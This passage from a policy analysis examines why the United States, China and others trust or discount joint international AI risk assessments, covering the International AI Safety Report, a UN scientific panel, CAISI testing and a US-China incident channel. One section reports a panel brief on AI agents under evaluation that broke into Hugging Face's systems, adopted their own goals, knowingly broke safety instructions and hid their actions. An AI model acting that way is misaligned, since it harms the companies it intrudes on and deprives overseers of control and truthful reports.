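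These complaints are about rules and standards. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House accepted that the most powerful AI systems may create new national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, which the Safety Report also covers. But it wanted the US government to lead in evaluating them, with CAISI in charge, partly because it thought adversaries would probably soon have the dangerous capabilities found in American models.

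Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, made both kinds of objection at the Security Council on 24 September 2025. He objected to authority, saying the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. But he also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations he considered dangers to progress. Bengio had told the same meeting that AI might one day escape human control irreversibly. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces the American position partly to this scepticism about large-scale risks. Putting CAISI's name on a report about loss of control would probably not have changed Kratsios's mind.

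Even then, the administration did not want to exclude the UN entirely. *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that President Trump hoped the UN could play a constructive role in using AI to verify compliance on biological weapons.

The American statement on the UN Panel in February 2026 was mainly about authority. The Panel had not yet produced any findings to object to. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called the Panel an overreach of the UN's "mandate and competence", Newsday reported. She said the United States "will not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also criticised the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members, though Secretary-General António Guterres replied that they came from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies.

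Guterres has given Washington some grounds to fear ceding authority to the Panel, even though the Panel has no power to regulate. At the AI summit in New Delhi a week after the vote, he described an international architecture for AI that "starts with" the Panel, according to Common Dreams (2026). In July he opened the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which draws on the Panel's reports, by calling for a global governance system. An official who wants to stop such a system might well oppose the Panel first, however accurate its reports are.

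The State Department sounded more open in June 2026. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* reported that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw possible benefits in working with other countries to identify "real-world harms", such as cyber threats and deepfakes. He added that the administration had not yet decided how far to go. Identifying harms is a form of risk assessment, and the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 followed within weeks.

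The United States is also willing to discuss AI risks with China, its main rival. After a summit in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). If American officials objected mainly to hearing about risks from Chinese experts, they would have little use for that channel. But they can leave a bilateral talk, and no third country can cite it as a basis for global rules. The contrast suggests that concern over authority explains more of the American position than distrust of Chinese advice, though a channel for incidents is much narrower than a scientific review.

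### China's preference for the UN

China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke just before Kratsios at the Security Council. He supported a central role for the UN and welcomed the new Panel. He wanted AI rules and standards to be based on broad consensus, criticised technological barriers and the overuse of national security arguments, and called for more help for poorer countries. PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans* describes China's July 2025 action plan as combining a UN-based framework with respect for national sovereignty and global coordination on risk testing.

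These positions are reasonable. Most countries have no institute that can test a leading AI model, but at the UN they can at least help decide who assesses the risks for them. China also has its own reason, because it is outside the Network but has experts on the UN Panel.

Beijing has also tried to shape the Panel's agenda. In February 2026 its representative urged members to make capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) a "core issue" in their work. Many governments agree. Tanner and colleagues note that in the consultations before the July dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. But prioritizing capacity-building could weaken the Panel's coverage of the most advanced models.

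A less generous interpretation is that China gives up very little by endorsing the Panel. The Panel cannot inspect a Chinese laboratory or bind a Chinese company, and strict limits on the most advanced AI would fall mainly on the United States. The Panel's first report estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. If both countries cut that capacity by the same percentage, the United States would lose five times as much computing power as China. A government in China's position could gain by praising the Panel whether or not it believed the report, so the praise is weak evidence of belief.

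Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised took a similar view of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China is setting up, calling it "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. But they also noted that risk categories from the Safety Report appear in Chinese AI law and guide efforts to track those risks, which is harder to explain as a diplomatic gesture. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously without evidence of much more capable AI.

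### What should change the weight

If interests drive the discount, a government should change the weight it gives a joint report when its interests change, even if the report stays the same. A change of administration in Washington would be a fairly clean test, because the new administration would inherit the same institutes, intelligence and access to American companies. If national assessments deserve more weight only because they are better, it should treat a given joint report much as its predecessor did. If it began to rely on a report that its predecessor had dismissed, politics would more likely explain the change.

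Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes that Kratsios's rejection of global governance differed in tone from the earlier American stance at the Security Council. This shift only suggests that conflicting interests explain the discount, because it concerned authority over AI rather than risk assessments, and the science had also advanced in the meantime.

A change in strategic position is harder to interpret. If Chinese companies overtook American ones, Washington might welcome international limits and the panels that could justify them, while Beijing might lose its enthusiasm. But the United States would also have less access to the world's most capable models, so even an official who cared only about the quality of evidence would rely more on joint reports.

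How officials react to different findings in the same report could help show which motive explains the discount. An official who suspects Chinese nominees of bias should give extra weight to a warning about Chinese models, because those nominees had reason to resist it. An official who worries about the Panel's authority should be reluctant to endorse even that warning, because endorsing it would strengthen the Panel. If the problem is cheap talk, officials should discount repeatable test results only a little and judgements about distant catastrophes much more.

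## The view that an outside assessment can count for more than a national one

Officials in Brazil or Indonesia have reason to suspect an American institute of serving American interests, much as an American official may suspect a UN panel of serving rival ones. For them, a joint assessment could count for more than a national one. Political scientists developed much of the reasoning behind this view while studying why powerful states ask international bodies to approve military action that they could take alone.

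### Why approval from a divided body is informative

*Coercion Through IOs* (Thompson 2006) starts from research on committees in the US Congress. If everyone on a committee favors farm subsidies, it will recommend them whatever the facts, so the rest of Congress learns little from its advice. A committee with members on both sides of the chamber's political center is more credible, because a proposal has to win over members who are inclined to oppose it. Thompson applies this to the UN Security Council, whose fifteen members come from different regions and have conflicting interests. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

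An endorsement is weaker evidence the more often the body would endorse a false claim. Suppose an official in Brazil thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a new Chinese AI model can break into water utilities. She thinks an American institute would warn of the danger 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 60 per cent of the time if it were not, since American companies gain when other countries avoid Chinese models. The institute's warning multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, raising her estimate to 27 per cent. A panel with both American and Chinese members would warn less readily, say 60 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent if it were not. The panel's warning multiplies the original odds by six, raising her estimate to 60 per cent.

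The panel in this example misses more real dangers than the institute does, so its silence is less reassuring. Her estimate falls to 10 per cent if the panel says nothing, compared with about 6 per cent if the institute says nothing. A national institute can be the better source when it declines to criticise a rival, or when it criticises its own country's companies.

The argument holds only if the audience knows roughly what the body's members want, some of those members want something different from the state making the claim, and the body sometimes refuses to endorse a claim. If it approved every claim, its approval would be no evidence that a claim was true. The Security Council meets the third condition, since it did not endorse the interventions in Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003. An improvised coalition usually fails the second, because the states that join already agree with its leader.

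According to Thompson, a state that goes through a divided body also loses freedom of action, has to work to reach agreement, faces delay and comes under closer scrutiny afterwards. A state with aggressive plans would not want to accept these burdens, so other governments can take a state's acceptance of them as a sign of limited aims.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States obtained twelve Security Council resolutions before going to war. Almost forty countries sent personnel, but the United States supplied the vast majority of the forces, and Thompson argues that it wanted political support more than military help. One administration official conceded that the effort "did not flow from lofty principles of international unity". The public seems to have reasoned similarly before the next Iraq war. In a January 2003 poll that Thompson cites, two-thirds of Canadians said they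 would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraqi weapons. This was only one poll, with a hypothetical question, but Canada is a close American ally.

Chapman (2009), in *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy*, tested the argument on Americans, using changes in presidential approval when the United States entered military disputes between 1946 and 2001. Approval changed significantly more when the Security Council had passed a supportive resolution while its veto-holding members' preferences were further from American ones. This fits the theory well, because liking the UN alone would not explain why the Council's preferences mattered. However, a Council with distant preferences probably backs the United States only when the case is unusually strong, and a strong case could raise approval by itself.

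### Warnings about a rival's AI models

CAISI's focus on Chinese models in its published evaluations may be justified, but a reader in Jakarta can't easily tell whether CAISI chose those models because they are dangerous or because they compete with American ones. She would have the same trouble judging a Chinese institute's warning about an American model. She would find it much harder to dismiss a finding as industrial policy if scientists from both countries had signed it.

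British participation in the joint study of Kimi K3 helps less because, on Thompson's reasoning, the study resembles the work of a coalition of like-minded states and does little to reassure people who suspect the motives behind it. Joint work does offer some protection against technical mistakes. AISI has also published results that embarrassed American companies, which makes it more credible than an ally that automatically sided with the United States.

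Agreement between the United States and China might not satisfy everyone either. Suppose experts from the two countries jointly concluded that freely downloadable models were too dangerous to release. An Indian official could see this as the two leading AI powers denying everyone else access. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from a Geneva security policy centre, notes that India and many poorer countries judge AI governance by who gets access to the most advanced models. To persuade these countries, a panel would need members who share that concern.

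Today's joint reports also don't give countries the power to withhold approval, which helps make a Security Council resolution informative. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes its advisory panel as representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, who gave "technical feedback only". China's nominee could object to a passage but could not block it. This protects the text from political bargaining, but it makes a nominee's name in the report weak evidence that the nominee agrees with any particular finding. A signed list of the findings each expert accepts would be stronger evidence.

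If the US government wanted other countries to avoid a dangerous Chinese model, it might therefore gain from a joint assessment that it didn't need itself. The drawbacks would be similar to those Thompson describes. American officials would have to wait for agreement, show rivals some of their evidence and probably let the panel run the same tests on American models. Accepting those terms would itself suggest that they cared more about safety than about market share.

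### Persuading the powerful state itself

This theory mostly concerns third parties. Thompson assumes that national leaders are already well informed about security policy and that international bodies know no more than they do. Foreign leaders learn about the powerful state's intentions from an international body's endorsement, and foreign publics learn whether the state's policy is reasonable. Under these assumptions, the state's own leaders learn nothing from the endorsement, so the theory is compatible with Washington heavily discounting international assessments.

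This also fits the argument from conflicting interests. A panel drawn from many countries may have aims far from an American official's but close to a Brazilian official's, so the American can find its report vague while the Brazilian finds it informative.

Fang and Stone, in *International Organizations as Policy Advisors*, ask when an international body can persuade the government responsible for acting, including an authoritarian one. In their model, the body and the country's own experts each have private evidence about a possible crisis, and the experts' evidence is better. The government can decide for itself or hand the decision to the experts, and it alone bears the burden of changing policy.

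In an example with invented numbers, a crisis has a 50 per cent chance of occurring, the panel's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, and the experts' evidence is right 90 per cent of the time. The government loses 1 if it chooses the wrong policy and 0.6 if it takes action, whether or not there is a crisis. Suppose first that the experts follow the evidence. The panel would then want them in charge even when its own evidence pointed to no crisis, because they would be wrong 10 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a government that did nothing. The panel would therefore raise the alarm whatever its evidence showed, so the government would learn nothing from the alarm.

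Now suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the experts would demand action whatever the evidence. If the panel sees no sign of a crisis, putting the experts in charge would produce the wrong policy 34 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent if the government did nothing. The panel therefore prefers to stay quiet in that case, which makes its alarms believable. After an alarm, the government puts the chance of a crisis at 70 per cent. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 0.70, compared with about 0.66 for handing the decision to the experts, so the government hands it over. It would not have done so without the alarm.

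A panel can therefore persuade a government when it is more moderate than the government's own experts. Persuasion fails if those experts might be attached to the status quo, because the panel then loses nothing by raising a false alarm. Experts who are attached to the status quo would leave policy unchanged anyway, and those who aren't might improve it.

This is discouraging for a panel that wants to influence Washington now. CAISI has orders to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation, so it looks more like an expert who favors the status quo than one who always demands action. Bengio's public support for red lines also makes it harder for American officials to see his panels as moderate. A panel might do better when a government fears that its own advisers are too alarmed and wants to know whether anyone less easily alarmed agrees with them.

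Fang and Stone interpret China's shift on climate change this way. After the IPCC's 2007 report, the Politburo devoted a study session to the subject for the first time, and that April an engineer with a background in renewable energy for cars became science minister. The sequence fits the model, but China's years in international climate negotiations could have raised the standing of its environmental experts even without the report.

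An outside assessment can also influence a powerful government through its voters. Fang (2008), in *The Informational Role of International Institutions and Domestic Politics*, modelled democratic leaders deciding whether to consult an international institution. She found that even a leader with a private agenda can be forced to behave like one who cares only about the outcome. If American voters trusted a joint AI panel, a president who ignored its warnings might similarly lose support. But this depends on voters paying attention, and a panel's report on AI is much less visible than a vote on war.

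### Influence through legislatures, companies and other states

A joint report can also affect policy without persuading the president. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented the law as filling a gap left by the federal government.

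Legislative staff clearly used the Safety Report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, quotes on its first page the report's warning that waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". The staff used the quotation to answer critics who thought the evidence too thin to justify regulation. They also organised their own survey of the dangers around the report's three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks).

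The influence on the law itself is harder to find. In September, a second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection kept the three categories but no longer quoted the report in its opening summary. By then the bill defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and other serious crimes, or a model's escape from control. That definition leaves out most of what the Safety Report calls systemic risks, such as job losses and the concentration of AI development in a few countries.

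The findings at the start of the California Legislature's *SB 53* credit a different source, a working group that Newsom set up in September 2024. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), may have carried some of the Safety Report's ideas into the bill. Both reports discuss an "evidence dilemma" (for the Californian report, see Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*). But Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had already tried to pass a stricter law in 2024, before the Safety Report's first edition. His office also described SB 53 as codifying safety commitments that companies had made voluntarily. The Safety Report gave the bill's supporters a good argument, but these texts don't show that any provision would have been different without it.

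SB 53 could lead companies to use later joint work, because it requires large developers to describe their approach to incorporating international standards into their safety frameworks. They don't have to adopt any standards, and they are more likely to use the Network's guidance on testing than the Safety Report, which is a review of research rather than a standard. More speculatively, a judge deciding whether a company should have foreseen some harm could consult a published international review.

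State laws may also bring these ideas back to Washington. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that AI laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois and other states share core priorities with international approaches, and that people drafting a possible federal bill are drawing on those state measures. It attributes the similarity to governments and companies influencing one another over time. Joint reports could have contributed to that influence, but the paper doesn't single them out.

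National institutes can use a joint report to decide what to work on. According to Tanner and colleagues, both the Safety Report and the UN Panel's first report identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a model. An institute could design tests to fill those gaps even if its government had refused to endorse either report.

The evidence from China is weaker. The claim that Chinese AI law uses the Safety Report's risk categories rests on Tanner and colleagues' summary of anonymous remarks. The GCSP article describes similar concerns in Chinese documents, including a framework with a special tier for advanced systems from TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia, a Chinese AI safety organisation, also call for tests of extreme risks before release. But the article finds the same concerns in the United States, South Korea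 and the United Arab Emirates, and governments could have reached them separately because the dangers are the same. The report's influence on Chinese law remains unverified, and a Chinese rule that cited the report or copied its categories would be much better evidence.

### Governments also ignore their own experts

A government that ignores a joint report may also ignore its own scientists. Tanner and colleagues point out that the June 2026 executive order on AI gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consultative role. California is a clearer example. Its working group had recommended third-party assessments, and in July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed implementing this through annual independent audits starting in 2030. By September, legislators had removed the audits to address opponents' concerns. Foreign authorship cannot explain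 the removal, because California had commissioned the advice itself.

Suppose a government acts on 10 per cent of the warnings it receives from joint panels and 12 per cent of comparable warnings from its own experts. Joint authorship then explains very little of the neglect, even though the 10 per cent figure looks like a severe discount on its own.

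## What the United States, China and others have done with AI assessments

From the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to December 2026, the US government backed one edition of the Safety Report and declined to back the next. It let the United Nations create a scientific panel on AI, then voted against the panel's members. It also issued an order that led an American company to switch off its two most advanced models. Outsiders know the evidence behind that order mainly from the company's own account. China's public conduct was steadier and more favourable to joint work. Almost all of these episodes are endorsements or actions, so readers have to infer what officials believed.

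### The Safety Report under two administrations

The governments that met at Bletchley jointly requested the Safety Report, so the United States and China were both among its original sponsors. The first edition, published in January 2025, carried the name of the US Department of Commerce. This endorsement came mostly from the Biden administration, since Donald Trump had been back in office for only nine days and the advisory work behind the report was already finished.

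When the second edition appeared in February 2026, Bengio said that US officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. Britain, China and the European Union backed it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) counts 29 nations that nominated someone to the advisory panel, down from 30 in a late 2025 update. The drop is consistent with only the United States leaving, though other members may also have joined or left.

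The Commerce Department did not explain the decision not to sign when a reporter asked. American officials may have disliked the report, or they may have been avoiding international agreements in general, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization only weeks before. The American comments on drafts slightly favour the first explanation, because a government with a fixed rule against signing would have had less reason to spend staff time on the text. But technical staff may have commented routinely before political appointees refused to sign. Officials could also have wanted to soften a report that other governments would read, even though they never meant to endorse it.

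The US government didn't ignore the report, since someone in Washington read the drafts closely enough to respond. Later American policy also addressed dangers that the report had stressed. The report found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed attackers were using AI in cyber operations, and it recommended testing models before release. In June the president ordered a process for giving the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. American agencies' own evidence could have led to the same policy, so the order doesn't show that the report influenced it. But it does suggest that officials who refused to sign the report accepted some of its content.

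### Two decisions at the United Nations

The General Assembly created the UN Panel by consensus in August 2025, which means that no country asked for a vote. The United States could easily have done so. At the same meeting, it requested a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It complained that the text duplicated existing UN work. Since the administration was willing to oppose 114 countries alone over such a minor text, it was evidently not yet determined to stop an AI panel.

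Less than six months later, on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 people whom the secretary-general had recommended as members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

When the United States voted not to endorse the Panel, the Panel had not yet produced any findings for it to discount. The US representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", but most of her argument was about the UN's authority.

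What had changed since August is less clear. In both August and February, the United States had the same president, the same institutes and roughly the same lead in AI, so neither its power nor the quality of its own evidence explains the shift. But by February the Panel had members, some of them nominated by rival governments. The administration had also attacked global governance of AI at the Security Council in September and completed its exit from two major international arrangements in January. The August consensus may also have reflected inattention more than approval.

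At the February meeting, the Assembly also appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the UN's Joint Inspection Unit without a vote, so Washington had not given up on UN bodies altogether. But that unit investigates the UN's own administration and has no authority over American technology. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee's links to state institutions, but it joined the European Union's statement welcoming the Panel. The vote count alone therefore doesn't show that Ukraine distrusted one nominee but supported the Panel.

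### The Panel's first findings

The United States still sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to take part when the Panel presented its first report in Geneva in July. According to Tanner and colleagues, she emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. The European Commission's representative instead stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline. Working-level attendance does not commit a government to anything, and an official might go to learn from a report, argue with it or see how others react.

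The Panel soon came closer to a usable finding. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 21 September the Panel published a brief on the incident, which the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) summarised. The Panel found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents.

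The brief came out within months of the breach, far faster than the yearly reports, and the Panel's findings did not need UN approval. The brief also covered practical measures, including incident reporting. Four days after it was published, the United States and China announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents.

That timing is weak evidence of influence. American and Chinese negotiators had discussed AI in their trade talks by 24 September, and such discussions take time to prepare. The two governments did not mention the Panel or any other assessor in the sentences announcing the channel. The White House had also finished a framework for testing models' hacking ability by early August, more than a month before the brief.

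A national investigation of the same breach would be a much better comparison. If the NSA reached the Panel's conclusions from the same evidence, and American officials who had dismissed the brief then changed their plans, that would be close to the definition of a discount. If they dismissed both, the Panel's international authorship would not explain their inaction.

### CAISI and the security agencies

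The American government has used national assessments more visibly than joint ones. CAISI's predecessor signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, under Biden, and CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Testing agreements grew under the new administration, while American support for the Safety Report ended. A loss of interest in AI risk would not by itself explain this difference, because it should have reduced both.

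Officials have also cited CAISI's findings, especially on Chinese models. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models in autumn 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the weaknesses it found showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. That message served American companies as well as American security, so Lutnick had a reason to cite the findings whether or not he believed them.

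CAISI's standing is lower than this suggests. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up early government access to advanced models. He gave the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and gave CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only a consultative role. The Treasury is also to run a clearinghouse through which companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

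Tanner and colleagues point out that the order stated no purpose for the 30 days of early access beyond deciding whether a model counts as "covered". They also found it unclear whether this access would inform CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them. By August, the White House had worked out part of the plan. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials had completed a framework for assessing the offensive cyber capabilities of leading models before wide release, though companies can decline to take part.

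These actions concern how the government will produce assessments. They show that officials took the cyber risk seriously, but not which finding persuaded them.

CAISI's minor role complicates the idea that American officials simply prefer national work. If they gave a finding more weight merely because Americans had produced it, CAISI would have been a natural choice to lead. Its role may be minor because the NSA knows far more about computer attacks than a small standards office does. Officials may also want control over the findings, since the NSA's stay secret while CAISI publishes some of its own. Either explanation implies that officials prefer some American assessors to others, and the difference between CAISI and the NSA may matter to them as much as the difference between CAISI and the UN.

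### The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

The most forceful American action on an AI risk came on 12 June, ten days after the executive order, when Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, wherever that person was. The rule covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Access returned on 1 July.

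Little is publicly known about the evidence behind the order. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic said that officials had given it "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". A jailbreak gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent, and a narrow one works only for a limited range of requests. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not released the order itself.

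Anthropic had an interest in making the evidence sound thin. The government may have had more evidence that it was unwilling to share, which is another form of the disclosure dilemma. The company's description also does not specify who found the weakness, how they tested it or whether CAISI had any part in the decision. Officials acted before finishing the assessment framework that the president had ordered on 2 June.

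A review of published research, such as the Safety Report, supports different decisions from a claim about one jailbreak. Comparing the two cases therefore doesn't show that Washington will act on a few spoken sentences from its own people while ignoring a hundred international experts.

Officials also don't need to be confident in evidence to act on it. Suppose they thought that misuse of the models would do 100 units of harm, and that losing access to them for a few weeks would do 5. Suspending access then makes sense if there is more than a 5 per cent chance that doing so prevents the misuse. An official could think the evidence was probably wrong and still sign the letter. The finding may have had an effect because the response was quick and reversible, at least from the government's point of view. Warnings in joint reports seldom come with such a response.

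Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised said that many members of Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to leading US models. These governments had suddenly lost service because of an American risk assessment, and had no evidence that they could examine. They might have learned from a joint assessment whether the danger justified the interruption.

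### China, Britain and the European Union

China's record on joint assessments consists almost entirely of endorsements. It backed the 2026 Safety Report and welcomed the UN Panel. On 28 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether dialogue between China and the United States would be enough to govern AI globally. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China wanted the UN to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Guo endorsed the UN's authority, but his reply is little evidence of how Chinese officials weigh a UN finding on, say, cyberattacks.

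The best hint of actual use is the anonymous remark that the Safety Report's risk categories appear in Chinese AI law. Borrowing categories is a modest kind of use, because a regulator could sort risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects while disagreeing with the report about how serious each one is.

Beijing has meanwhile been building its own joint institutions. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to host in Shanghai. That month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative in Geneva asking organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. If it succeeds, it could give Chinese testers more influence over which dangers others measure. Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by the end of June, gives Washington a similar advantage in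 supply chains. Both governments seem to prefer international work that they founded, though neither the World AI Cooperation Organization nor Pax Silica has yet produced a risk assessment that the other side could accept or ignore.

Britain commissioned the Safety Report, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). AISI houses the report's secretariat and also runs the government's own tests. The British government is unlikely to distrust a report that its own staff help produce, so it must rely on its own tests for other reasons, such as speed and detail. The same reasons could explain some of the American reliance on CAISI and the NSA.

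A government's endorsement of an assessment can be a poor guide to how it will regulate. The European Union backed the Safety Report in February, then in the summer postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The delay did not contradict the report, because those obligations mostly cover AI in settings such as hiring, education and essential services, and do not target the most advanced general-purpose models. But anyone who took the EU's support for the report as a sign of stricter rules would have been wrong in this case. If Washington had signed the report and then delayed a comparable rule, critics would probably have called its signature meaningless.

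### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk. In September 2026 they held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round of talks, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Neither man runs an institute that tests AI, and the trade setting suggests that both governments saw AI partly as something to bargain over.

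On 25 and 26 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, the United States and China announced a continuing dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which match closely and describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese State Council "in November".

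Public statements were a poor guide to how the US government viewed AI risk. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described American officials discussing limits with China while the president rejected them in public. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The UN vote likewise gave no sign of the joint test with Britain.

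Bessent gave the fullest account of the agenda on 10 November, in remarks for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would discuss sharing testing methods and setting up a direct way to warn each other of serious incidents. In a fuller text in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted them to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology and how to prevent misunderstandings.

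A week later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) said that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. That would be a notable change from Trump's position in September, but a brief item from a minor financial news site is weak evidence for it.

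It is unclear whether the planned November exchange took place. Officials could have held it alongside the summit or the trade talks without announcing it separately, or they could have skipped it.

Holding the dialogue suggests that both governments think a serious AI incident is likely enough to prepare for, but it has not produced a joint assessment. Sharing test methods could make later findings easier to compare, while an alert would be a national assessment that one rival sends to the other.

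Responses to such alerts might still show how much each side trusts the other. Bessent described warnings from each side about its own models. An American who suspected Chinese advice of slant should find a Chinese warning about a Chinese model easier to believe than a complaint about an American product, and should worry more that the warning understated the risk than that it exaggerated it. If American officials ignored even an alert that embarrassed Beijing, their distrust would go well beyond what conflicting interests could justify.

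### Which explanation fits

Four explanations could account for the American record. Leading AI states may neglect joint assessments simply because they are powerful enough to manage without them. They may have better evidence of their own, or they may want to deny international bodies authority over AI. Finally, the United States may be leaving international bodies in general, and AI is only one of the areas affected. The table compares each explanation with four of the episodes.

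| What happened | Power alone | Better national evidence | Concern over authority | General US withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US backed the 2025 Safety Report but not the 2026 edition | Does not fit | Fits weakly | Fits | Fits |
| China backed the 2026 edition | Does not fit | Fits partly | Fits | No prediction |
| The US let the UN create the Panel, then opposed its members | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits partly | Fits partly |
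| The US tested Kimi K3 with Britain and agreed to an AI dialogue with China | Does not fit | Fits partly | Fits | Does not fit |

Power alone is a poor explanation and doesn't account for the timing, because American behaviour changed while American power barely did. The United States was the leading AI state both when the Commerce Department put its name to the first edition and when the country declined to sign the second. China, the other leading power, took the opposite course in 2026, and Paraguay, which voted with the United States, is not an AI power. Power may still be necessary for some kinds of neglect, since a country with no institute of its own can't easily replace a joint report.

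Having better national evidence explains whether a state uses an international report better than it explains whether the state endorses it. American testing expanded between the two editions, so officials may have needed the second one less, but that is a weak reason to refuse to sign it, especially when signing is so easy. The explanation works better for Britain, which could offer CAISI a skilled partner for the Kimi K3 test. It fits China only in part. A state with no central testing institute should value outside reviews, but this doesn't show whether China's interest is sincere or just an easy diplomatic gesture.

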